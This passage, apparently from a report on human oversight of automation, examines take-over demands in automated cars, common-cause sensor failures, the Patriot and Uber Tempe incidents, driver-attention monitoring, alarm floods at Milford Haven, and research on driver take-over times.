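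When the car needs the driver back, it issues a "transition demand":

| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual warning along with a sound or vibration, suspend entertainment on its own screens, and keep driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthen the warning and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or similar physical signal |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver has not taken over |

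In that manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². Cars allowed to exceed 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing. After it has stopped, it must not move off without manual input.

Missing the ten-second deadline does not cause a mishap, unlike missing the haul truck's 3.5-second deadline. If the driver responds after 11 seconds, the car is already slowing down. The regulation therefore makes the car less dependent on the driver, although a car that stops in a highway lane may still be hit from behind.

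For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's highway exit, UNECE requires the car to issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 meters in ten seconds and needs another 163 meters to stop at the normal braking limit, so it must issue the demand at least 524 meters ahead. At 60 km/h, about 200 meters is enough.

The car can't give that much notice of something it has only just detected. It must issue the demand as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck. A car traveling at 130 km/h that first detects roadworks 300 meters ahead would reach them in 8.3 seconds if it kept its speed. It may slow down during the ten seconds, and it must be able to stop by itself before a blockage in its lane. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

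The ten-second minimum has one explicit exception. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin its minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. UNECE accepts that the system may then be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, and asks only that it "aim at" a safe return of control to the driver.

### The rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Because countries belong to different treaties, there are two sets of rules, a draft UN Regulation, No. 185, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The United States is a party to the treaty behind the second. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA,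 explains that each country must put such rules through its own national process.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on July 30, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Regulation 157 continues alongside it, and delegates were still discussing amendments to Regulation 157 in September 2026, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

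Under the new rules, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It does so in a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence, which must cover safe fallbacks and changes of control between car and driver. The rules depend more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

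The rules also distinguish systems that may call on a "fallback user" to take over from those that may not. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on how to read the rules, would clarify that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving the conditions they were designed for. A system without a fallback user does not depend on a human response, so there is no response time to calculate.

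For a system with a fallback user, the start of the handover is in dispute again. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a series of change requests in September and October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes. According to one request, the text does not clearly define when a car-initiated handover begins. They propose that an advance notice to get ready should not count as the start. Otherwise, a manufacturer whose car gave such a notice 15 seconds before asking the driver to take over could claim those 15 seconds as part of the handover.

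Another of these requests would have the car bring itself directly to a safe stop if there is too little time for a handover. The request's sponsors want to avoid giving control to someone unprepared. The working group that will consider these proposals first meets on December 7, 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

All of these calculations assume that a warning comes. UNECE Regulation 157 requires the cars it covers to recognize "all situations" in which they must return control to the driver, and requires the manufacturer to declare the types of situation. But it defines an unplanned event as one that is unknown in advance yet "assumed as very likely" to happen. A situation the manufacturer did not anticipate would not be on the list, and the car must demand that the driver take over for an unplanned event only "upon detection".

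A system can warn of some failures that nobody foresaw if it measures the danger itself instead of looking for particular causes. An alarm that detects a broken steering motor won't sound when a software error sends a haul truck off course, but one that measures the truck's distance from the edge will work whatever the cause.

But that alarm depends on a correct measurement. Akintoye and Harrow recount that at the Buncefield oil depot in England, a failed level sensor prevented a tank's high-level alarm from reaching the operator, who got no warning from it while the tank filled. An independent switch that should have cut off the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

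The haul truck could fail in the same way. Suppose its navigation system calculates that the truck is in the middle of the road when it is actually steering toward the edge. An alarm that uses the same calculated position would not sound. The mine could add a separate radar that measures the distance to the edge and sounds an alarm at 2 meters. The truck would reach that point after 2 seconds, and the operator would have 6 − 2 − 1.5 = 2.5 seconds. That is one second less than in the original example, but the alarm would work even when the navigation system is wrong.

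The engineer can then promise a warning for any failure that carries the truck toward the edge at up to 0.5 meters per second, provided that the radar, the radio link and the alarm still work. If the radio link fails as well, the operator hears no alarm and has no time to intervene, so the truck needs to stop by itself whenever it loses contact with the control room.

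## Whether the operator will notice the failure

The separate radar gives the haul truck's operator 2.5 seconds to intervene, but only if the operator notices the alarm. An operator who is reading a message may miss it, and one who has already heard forty alarms that morning may ignore it. An operator can be expected to notice a failure only if there is a sign that doesn't depend on the failed software, the operator is paying attention, and the sign stands out from other signals.

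### When the display repeats the mistake

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables two systems that are supposed to back each other up. The haul truck's steering and edge alarm would fail this way if both used the same wrong position. The operator's screen might use that position too, and could then show the truck safely in the middle of the road when it is near the edge. This is worse than a blank screen because it gives the operator a reason not to check.

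Suppose that on any shift the steering's position sensor has one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, and the alarm's sensor has the same. If they fail independently, both are wrong on one shift in a million. But if one failure in ten comes from something that affects both, such as thick dust, both are wrong on about one shift in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Reliability engineers approximate this as:

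Chance that both fail ≈ β × p

If p is the chance that one sensor fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both sensors fail from a common cause is βp, or 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Better sensors help less than they would if failures were independent, because halving p cuts the chance of an independent double failure to a quarter but only halves the chance of a shared one.

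In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a single bad sensor reading triggered both the automatic nose-down commands and misleading cockpit warnings. The US Army's Patriot air-defense system had a related weakness during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an insider's account of both shootdowns. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army's effort to improve its crews' vigilance.

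In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the crew gets most of its information about the target from the system that classified it.

The Patriot system mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defense. The crew had about a minute to decide and little information besides the system's classification. Other units might have corrected the mistake, but the UK Ministry of Defence found that the battery's communications suite was still in transit, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The ministry also concluded that the Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic query, had probably failed.

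After this shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any launch. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the missile and homed in on the F-18 instead.

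An Army board of inquiry decided that the officer had enough evidence to call off the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. Either way, looking again at the same false track would have been a poor check.

Missiles were also far rarer than aircraft. Brookings cites a Defense Science Board task force that counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of combat, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. This is only an illustration, since not every sortie passed near a Patriot battery, but it shows how a classifier that rarely mistakes aircraft for missiles can still be wrong in many of its missile reports.

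The obvious remedy is a source of information that does not share the fault. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific approval, which brought people outside the battery into the decision. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this approval process. No more missiles came during that campaign, so nobody learned whether the check would have worked in time.

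The Army also began teaching crews to query the system's classifications. This is a weaker check, because the answers come from the same system the crews are checking. Hawley reports that similar errors still occur in operational tests, especially when events don't follow the script.

### Wrong without a fault

Conventional fault detection checks for problems such as a missing signal, an impossible reading or a processor that has stopped responding. Perception software trained on examples can pass all these checks and still be wrong. It might label an overturned truck as a bridge even though the image is sharp, the processor is working and the answer arrives on time. The car has no correct label to compare with the software's answer.

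A confidence score helps only partly, because it usually comes from the same network and the same image. If a network has to divide 100 percent among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "road sign", its scores for a sofa lying in the road will also add up to 100 percent, and one of them may be high. Adding an "other" category gives the network an output for objects that don't seem to fit the other three, but engineers still have to decide what the car should do when it gets that output.

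*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hands-off driving feature whose perception software checks that the road is suitable, such as a divided highway with clear lane markings. If the software wrongly approves a road, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car still needs steering, even though no hardware or software has malfunctioned. The paper traces the hazard to a "latent learning problem" in the network.

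A conventional hazard analysis gave this feature the lowest rating, which carries no special safety requirements, partly because the driver remains responsible. A separate analysis of what the software might fail to recognize found that such failures could cause life-threatening injuries. The proposed remedy is "diverse sensing", which means confirming the type of road by different methods. This remedy is untested, and the remaining risk without it is assumed rather than measured to be too high.

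A system with diverse sensors also needs a sensible rule for when they disagree. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) describes a March 2024 crash in Philadelphia in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E, steering itself at 72 mph with its driver's hands off the wheel, hit a stopped car and killed two people. The forward camera had detected no threat. The system that combined radar and camera data detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, probably from the radar alone, but its confidence was too low to trigger emergency braking.

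Ford had a reason for this caution. Radar can mistake an overpass for an obstacle, and a car that brakes hard for an overpass may be hit from behind. For similar reasons, Ford designed the car's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. In the earlier cruise-control example, the car approaches a standing truck at 30 meters per second, or 67 mph. At that speed, this Ford's cruise control would not slow for the truck even when working as designed. The system would have no fault to report, so the driver would have to see for themselves that the car was not slowing for the truck.

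### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's procedures required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. The NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), documents the behavior of both the software and the operator, so the two can be compared.

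| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 s | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects her; label is "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Label switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicted path stays clear of the car | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Label is "bicycle"; predicted path still clear of the car | Looking down |
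| 1.5 s | Label is "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Label is "bicycle", directly in the car's path; holds off emergency braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding off | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages when the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |
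| 0 s | Car hits the pedestrian at about 39 mph | Has not yet braked |

The software tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could no longer calculate which way she was moving. The designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

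Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during that second, but did not design the car to alert her.

An alert at the start of the delay probably would not have prevented the collision. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so from 43 mph it needed about 20 meters to stop. To stop short of the pedestrian, it had to begin full braking about 1.1 seconds before impact. An alert at 1.2 seconds would have left the operator about a tenth of a second to begin braking, although braking later would still have reduced the speed of the collision. The radar had first detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before full braking had to begin, but that time was lost because the software kept changing its classification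 of her.

The operator could have used that time without help from the software. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. The pedestrian appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably farther than the video suggests.

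According to the board, the operator had been looking at her cell phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking toward the bottom of the center console. She looked there 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her longest look of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds. It happened on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, without incident. She had already completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

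Uber had installed a camera facing the operator, but the board found the company's oversight of its operators ineffective and listed this among the factors that contributed to the crash.

Uber had also switched off an independent safeguard, the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Both companies considered these incompatible with Uber's system because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

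Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact, 1.4 seconds before the last moment she could have braked to a full stop in time. If she had not responded, its automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures are a best case. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available during automated driving.

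### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People have trouble watching for rare events even when they are trying, so negligence may not fully explain the operator's long looks at her phone. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the 1940s, after reports that wartime radar operators were missing targets. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double step, and the observers had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

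Mackworth's observers had no other task, and the double step they watched for is easier to miss than a truck. A 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh came closer to the job of supervising automation. Volunteers performed two flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most malfunctions. The volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. They caught about a third when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 80 percent when it kept changing. In a second experiment, volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well even with constant reliability.

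Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. They concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. They explained complacency by how people divide their attention, without assuming laziness.

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied attention, objected to the word "complacency" altogether. He argued that an operator who checks a machine as often as its failure rate justifies will still miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was checking too little. His objection matters for deciding whom to blame. It also weakens the case for relying on operators, because telling them to be careful can't be enough if even sensible checking misses some failures.

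The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, and then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. This often includes watching the automation, which people do badly. If the computer was installed because it decides better or faster than a person, the person also has trouble checking its decisions as it makes them.

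Koopman gives a hypothetical example in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. If a car stops at only half the stop signs, its driver will be ready to brake at every one, but if it stops at 999 in a row, the driver probably won't be ready when it runs the thousandth. Making the car more reliable therefore makes each remaining failure more dangerous, though it can still reduce total crashes if failures become rare faster than drivers become inattentive.

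Military crews have the same difficulty. After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air-defense chief, asked how to get crews vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he was troubled by their "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". In Hawley's account, though, the Army had taught the crews to trust the system without question.

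### Monitoring the driver's attention

If operators cannot stay attentive, a machine can monitor them. Older cars did this by measuring whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly, which is a poor test. In a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. Newer systems use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head.

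The Ford that crashed in Philadelphia had such a camera, and so did a second Mach-E that hit a stopped car in San Antonio in February 2024, killing the stopped car's driver. Both Fords were in hands-free mode, and neither the Fords nor their drivers braked.

In San Antonio, the Ford's driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. His last five seconds went like this:

| Where he was looking | Duration |
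|---|---|
| Center screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Center screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Center screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second out of five, in three separate glances. The monitoring system rated him attentive for the whole period, with medium to high confidence. It gave an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. Under this rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96 percent of the time not looking at the road without ever getting an alert.

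The driver-monitoring camera recorded the Philadelphia driver looking toward the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash, but NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person look at a phone in that position in the same model of car, the system consistently recorded the person as looking at the road. The driver was also impaired by alcohol, so the phone was not the only reason she failed to respond.

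Euro NCAP, the European program that gives new cars safety ratings, has stricter criteria for its top ratings:

| Behavior | 2022 Ford | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Detect a total of 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 s | 2 s, for repeated short looks |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Recorded as looking at the road | Detect phone use |

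These criteria would have flagged the San Antonio driver, who looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. It is less clear whether another alert would have saved the other man's life, because the Ford had already alerted its driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he went back to the screen.

A warning can also return a driver's eyes to the road without making the driver act. In a 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit an obstacle they were looking at. Many had expected the car to deal with it. An attention monitor that tracks only the eyes cannot detect that expectation.

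Recent observations of ordinary driving also support the worry about attention. NTSB cites a 2025 study by Ian Reagan and colleagues, who found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same manufacturer. In another 2025 study, by Alexandra Mueller and colleagues, drivers using hands-on systems got a warning for taking their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. Both studies measured behavior, which is easier to observe than fatal crashes, so they are weaker evidence of how many deaths inattention causes.

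The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States had no equivalent requirement when the board reported in March, and the board asked regulators to require attention monitors that add up short looks away and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. The evidence for this is good but limited. Cameras can detect many lapses that steering wheel sensors miss, and both Ford crashes exposed gaps that better rules could close. But the effect of those rules on crashes is still mostly inferred.

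Koopman wants cars to do more than warn inattentive drivers. He wants the car to start driving more cautiously and, if the driver still does not respond, to come to a safe stop. The Fords already had a version of this, braking to about 6 mph or to a complete stop if the driver ignored a series of increasingly urgent alerts. In San Antonio, the system never reached the braking stage because the driver kept looking up for a fraction of a second at a time.

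Another approach is to have the driver share the steering with the car. The board cites 2024 research showing that this keeps drivers more engaged, although the car then keeps to the center of its lane less precisely. The finding fits the 1993 experiment, in which people watched an inconsistent machine more carefully than a consistent one. Shared steering only helps in systems that require hands on the wheel, so it could not have helped either Ford driver.

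Engineers can also reduce the need for a driver to notice anything. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to brake automatically for a stopped vehicle, by day and night. The cars must avoid the collision at up to 62 mph and at least begin braking at up to 90 mph. The board calculated that if a car traveling at 74 mph started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph, and the risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. Automatic braking did not come on in either Ford, and the rule does not cover them because both were built before it took effect.

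### Too many alarms to notice one

An attentive operator can still miss a good alarm when it arrives with hundreds of others. This happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. A thunderstorm disturbed the plant that morning, and the operators spent hours trying to keep it running. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up behind it and eventually overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which formed a cloud and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously.

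In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco Refinery in Milford Haven, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took 5 seconds to read and acknowledge, all 275 would have taken 23 minutes. The operators had 22 minutes between them, so they would have had no time to find out what was wrong. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control-room displays also failed to give them the necessary overview of the process.

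Fewer alarms would not have corrected the false valve reading, and operators might have missed even a correct reading among the alarms. But the alarms also made the false reading harder to catch. An operator with time to think could have compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out and worked out that the valve was shut.

*Milford Haven incident summary 24 Jul 94*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), recommends that a plant have no more alarms than the operator can effectively monitor, with the necessary response to each written down. An alarm that requires no response is a candidate for removal. The summary also recommends a critical high-level alarm on flare drums that promptly starts the removal of liquid.

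According to EEMUA's guide to alarm systems, first published in 1999, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable in steady operation. After a major upset, up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable, and more than a hundred is definitely excessive. The Milford Haven operators were getting about 250 in ten minutes.

These alarm limits draw on surveys of control rooms and on engineering judgment. They are useful targets that a plant can easily check itself against, but meeting them does not prove that an operator will notice the alarm that matters. Thirty alarms may be easier to manage than ten that all sound alike, if one of the thirty is clearly more urgent.

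Engineers can reduce the number of alarms by removing useless ones, grouping those with the same cause, and suppressing those that predictably follow from a shutdown. But a suppressed alarm may be the first sign of a second failure. Uber's silent delay and Ford's decision to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed also spared people false alarms, but prevented some real ones.

To judge whether an operator will notice an alarm, an assessor has to look at the conditions under which it will sound. The failure that triggers the important alarm often triggers many others, so a plant could average one alarm every ten minutes for years and still produce hundreds in the first ten minutes of a serious upset. Simulating such an upset is more useful than checking the average rate, because the assessor can count the alarms and see whether operators who don't know what is coming pick out the right one.

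## How long people take to respond

After picking out the right alarm from many, an operator still has to work out what is wrong, decide what to do, and do it. In the cruise-control example, these four steps took 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds.

The slowest step varies from job to job. For a driver holding a phone, it may be the action, because the driver has to put the phone down before returning both hands to the wheel. For a reactor crew, it is usually the diagnosis, since the crew can close a valve in seconds but may need 20 minutes to establish which one. For a remote operator in charge of several vehicles, the longest delay may come before any of the steps, while one vehicle waits for the operator to finish with another. An engineer who wants a faster response has to know where the delay occurs, because a louder alarm won't help a crew that heard the first one but can't tell what it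 means.

People also start acting before they have finished thinking. A driver may move a foot to the brake when a chime sounds, before seeing the truck. This makes the steps hard to time separately, so most driving researchers instead measure "take-over time", which runs from the car's request, or from the event on the road, to the driver's first input.

### Drivers in simulators

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control. In a typical study, a volunteer sits in a simulator and lets the car drive itself while reading or playing a game. The car then requests a take-over, for example because a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane, and a computer records when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies yielded 520 average times from 4,556 people. The mean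 of those averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest averages came from drivers who were given a 60-second countdown and so had no reason to hurry.

Many of the studies tested drivers under two conditions that differed in one respect:

| Difference between the conditions | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time before the deadline | 1.35 s slower |
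| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | 1.41 s faster |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |

The results for closed eyes, sound or vibration, and anticipation each rest on five or fewer studies. The drivers' age had no consistent effect.

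Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model in which each condition multiplies the average time. In this model, a driver who is looking at something other than the road, with free hands and no other traffic to consider, takes an average of 2.15 seconds to respond to an urgent, audible request. Holding a device multiplies the time by 1.26, and having to allow for other traffic multiplies it by 1.20, so a driver with both problems would take 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds on average. If the situation is not urgent, the time is multiplied by a further 1.59, for an average of 5.2 seconds.

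The last factor has little to do with ability. Drivers who have time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a long take-over time may mean that the driver was careful.

The experiments usually describe an emergency by its "time budget", which for an obstacle is the time from the request to the collision. This is longer than the time available to respond. If the car in the cruise-control example requested a take-over at the moment of the fault, the budget would be 7 seconds, but the driver would have to start braking within 4.7 seconds.

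In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 mph, either reading a newspaper or watching the system, and asked them to take over when there was no hazard on the road. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more. Designers therefore can't count on a quick response to a request when nothing on the road looks dangerous, although the longest times may not apply in an emergency.

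Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues later tested 30 people on public roads (*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, 2023), giving each four requests to take over after five or six minutes of automated driving. For 72 percent of the requests, the driver looked at the instrument panel before putting hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal and switching off the automation. The order and timing of these actions varied, but every driver had switched off the automation within 10 seconds.

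### After the hands return to the wheel

Drivers need time to steer steadily after the automation switches off. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds compared handovers at regular intervals with handovers triggered when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. In both conditions, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their position in the lane.

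Wandering a little may do no harm on a straight, empty road, but a driver who has to swerve around an obstacle five seconds after taking over must do it while their steering is still unsteady. Teslarati reports that researchers at Stanford found the moments after the handoff especially risky if the car's speed has changed since the driver last steered. The same turn of the wheel has more effect at higher speed, so a driver who last steered in slow traffic may turn it too far.

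Simulators may exaggerate the problem. In Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues' *Automation Aftereffects*, 17 people drove through a roadwork zone on a test track, twice after driving manually, once after a short period of automation and once after a long one. The aftereffects were smaller than simulator studies had suggested. But *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites a road study in which drivers' visual attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to normal. So the effect outlasts the take-over, but the figure of 35 to 40 seconds may not apply to real cars.

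Hesitation also affects braking. The cruise-control example assumes that the driver brakes at full force from the start. If the driver brakes at half force for the first two seconds while still working out what is happening, the car hits the truck at about 9 meters per second, even though the driver started early enough for full braking to prevent the collision.

### Newer evidence from the road

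*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest recent set of real take-overs, with 16,446 from 364 people driving with Level 2 systems. These drivers may step in without any request. Excluding turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights left 6,206 take-overs. When drivers braked or steered, they usually began just before the automation switched off, so the recorded switch to manual driving came after the response had started.

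In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 percent of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. They estimate that half of the conflicts took more than 2.1 seconds to resolve and about a quarter took more than five.

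The figure of 78.5 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because the time to collision can fall even when the driver is braking hard enough. A car 40 meters behind a slower one and closing at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the driver brakes at a steady 2 m/s² and the other car keeps its speed, the gap stops shrinking after 5 seconds, with 15 meters to spare. The time to collision still dips to 3.9 seconds before it rises. It rises only when the braking exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap. That threshold is 10² ÷ 40 = 2.5 m/s² at first and falls as the car slows.

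Reviewers labeled 323 of the recorded take-overs as cases of rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40 percent of those, the time to collision dropped below 2 seconds after the driver had taken over.

Recordings like these capture real traffic and danger, which no simulator can. But they include no takeover request to measure from, so they can't show how long a driver took to notice and diagnose the problem. They also leave out drivers who never took over.

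In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) used a clearer starting signal, the attention warnings from Tesla's Autopilot. For a month, they followed 14 drivers who were new to partial automation. According to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a press release reposted on a car forum, the drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. In 72 of 3,858 cases, or about one in 54, they didn't respond fast enough. Nudging the wheel takes hardly any diagnosis or decision, so a driver who also had to find out why the car was drifting would need longer.

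Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied that diagnosis by putting eight professional driving examiners in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden driver simulated the automation in Dutch traffic jams. The examiners received 54 calm requests to take over and 34 urgent ones. Several looked for the cause of a request and couldn't find it. One was surprised by a request when little was happening and wondered whether he or she had missed something.

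The experiment produced no response times, and the examiners were far more watchful than ordinary drivers, partly because they had to think aloud. But it does show that timing the button press can miss part of the response, because a driver can press the button promptly and still be searching for the hazard. A request that included its reason, such as roadworks ahead, could shorten the search.

Some cars give the driver too little time to respond. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars that were about to leave their lane requested a take-over only about half a second beforehand. That is less than the shortest of the 520 average take-over times that Zhang and colleagues collected.

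### Newer simulator studies

For *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a simulator study for Britain's Department for Transport, researchers at two universities analyzed data from 87 people to find out how distraction affects drivers. Each person took eight automated drives of two to four minutes, with different activities, and had 30 seconds to take over at the end of each drive. They were told to do so when they felt "ready and safe".

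With nothing else to do, people took 3.1 to 3.6 seconds on average to respond, depending on the site and the traffic. After playing a game on a handheld phone, they took 4.6 seconds at one site and 5.3 at the other. Individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds, and some exceeded the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157.

When they took over, 12 percent of the people playing the phone game at University College London had stopped it and put the phone away, compared with 83 percent at Loughborough University. This may be because the two sites timed take-overs differently. London counted the first touch of the wheel or pedals as a take-over, whereas at Loughborough the driver had to say "Ready to drive" and a researcher then handed over control. The simulators also differed, and Loughborough had only 24 participants. If the procedure did cause the difference, London's faster times partly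 measure how soon people would drive with the game still running.

Drivers woken from sleep can take minutes to respond. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025), nine people napped during 33 simulated drives and took over when an alarm woke them. They needed 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 at most. They were under no time pressure, so some could probably have been quicker, but ten seconds' notice would still be too little to rely on if drivers were allowed to sleep.

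### Pilots and control-room crews

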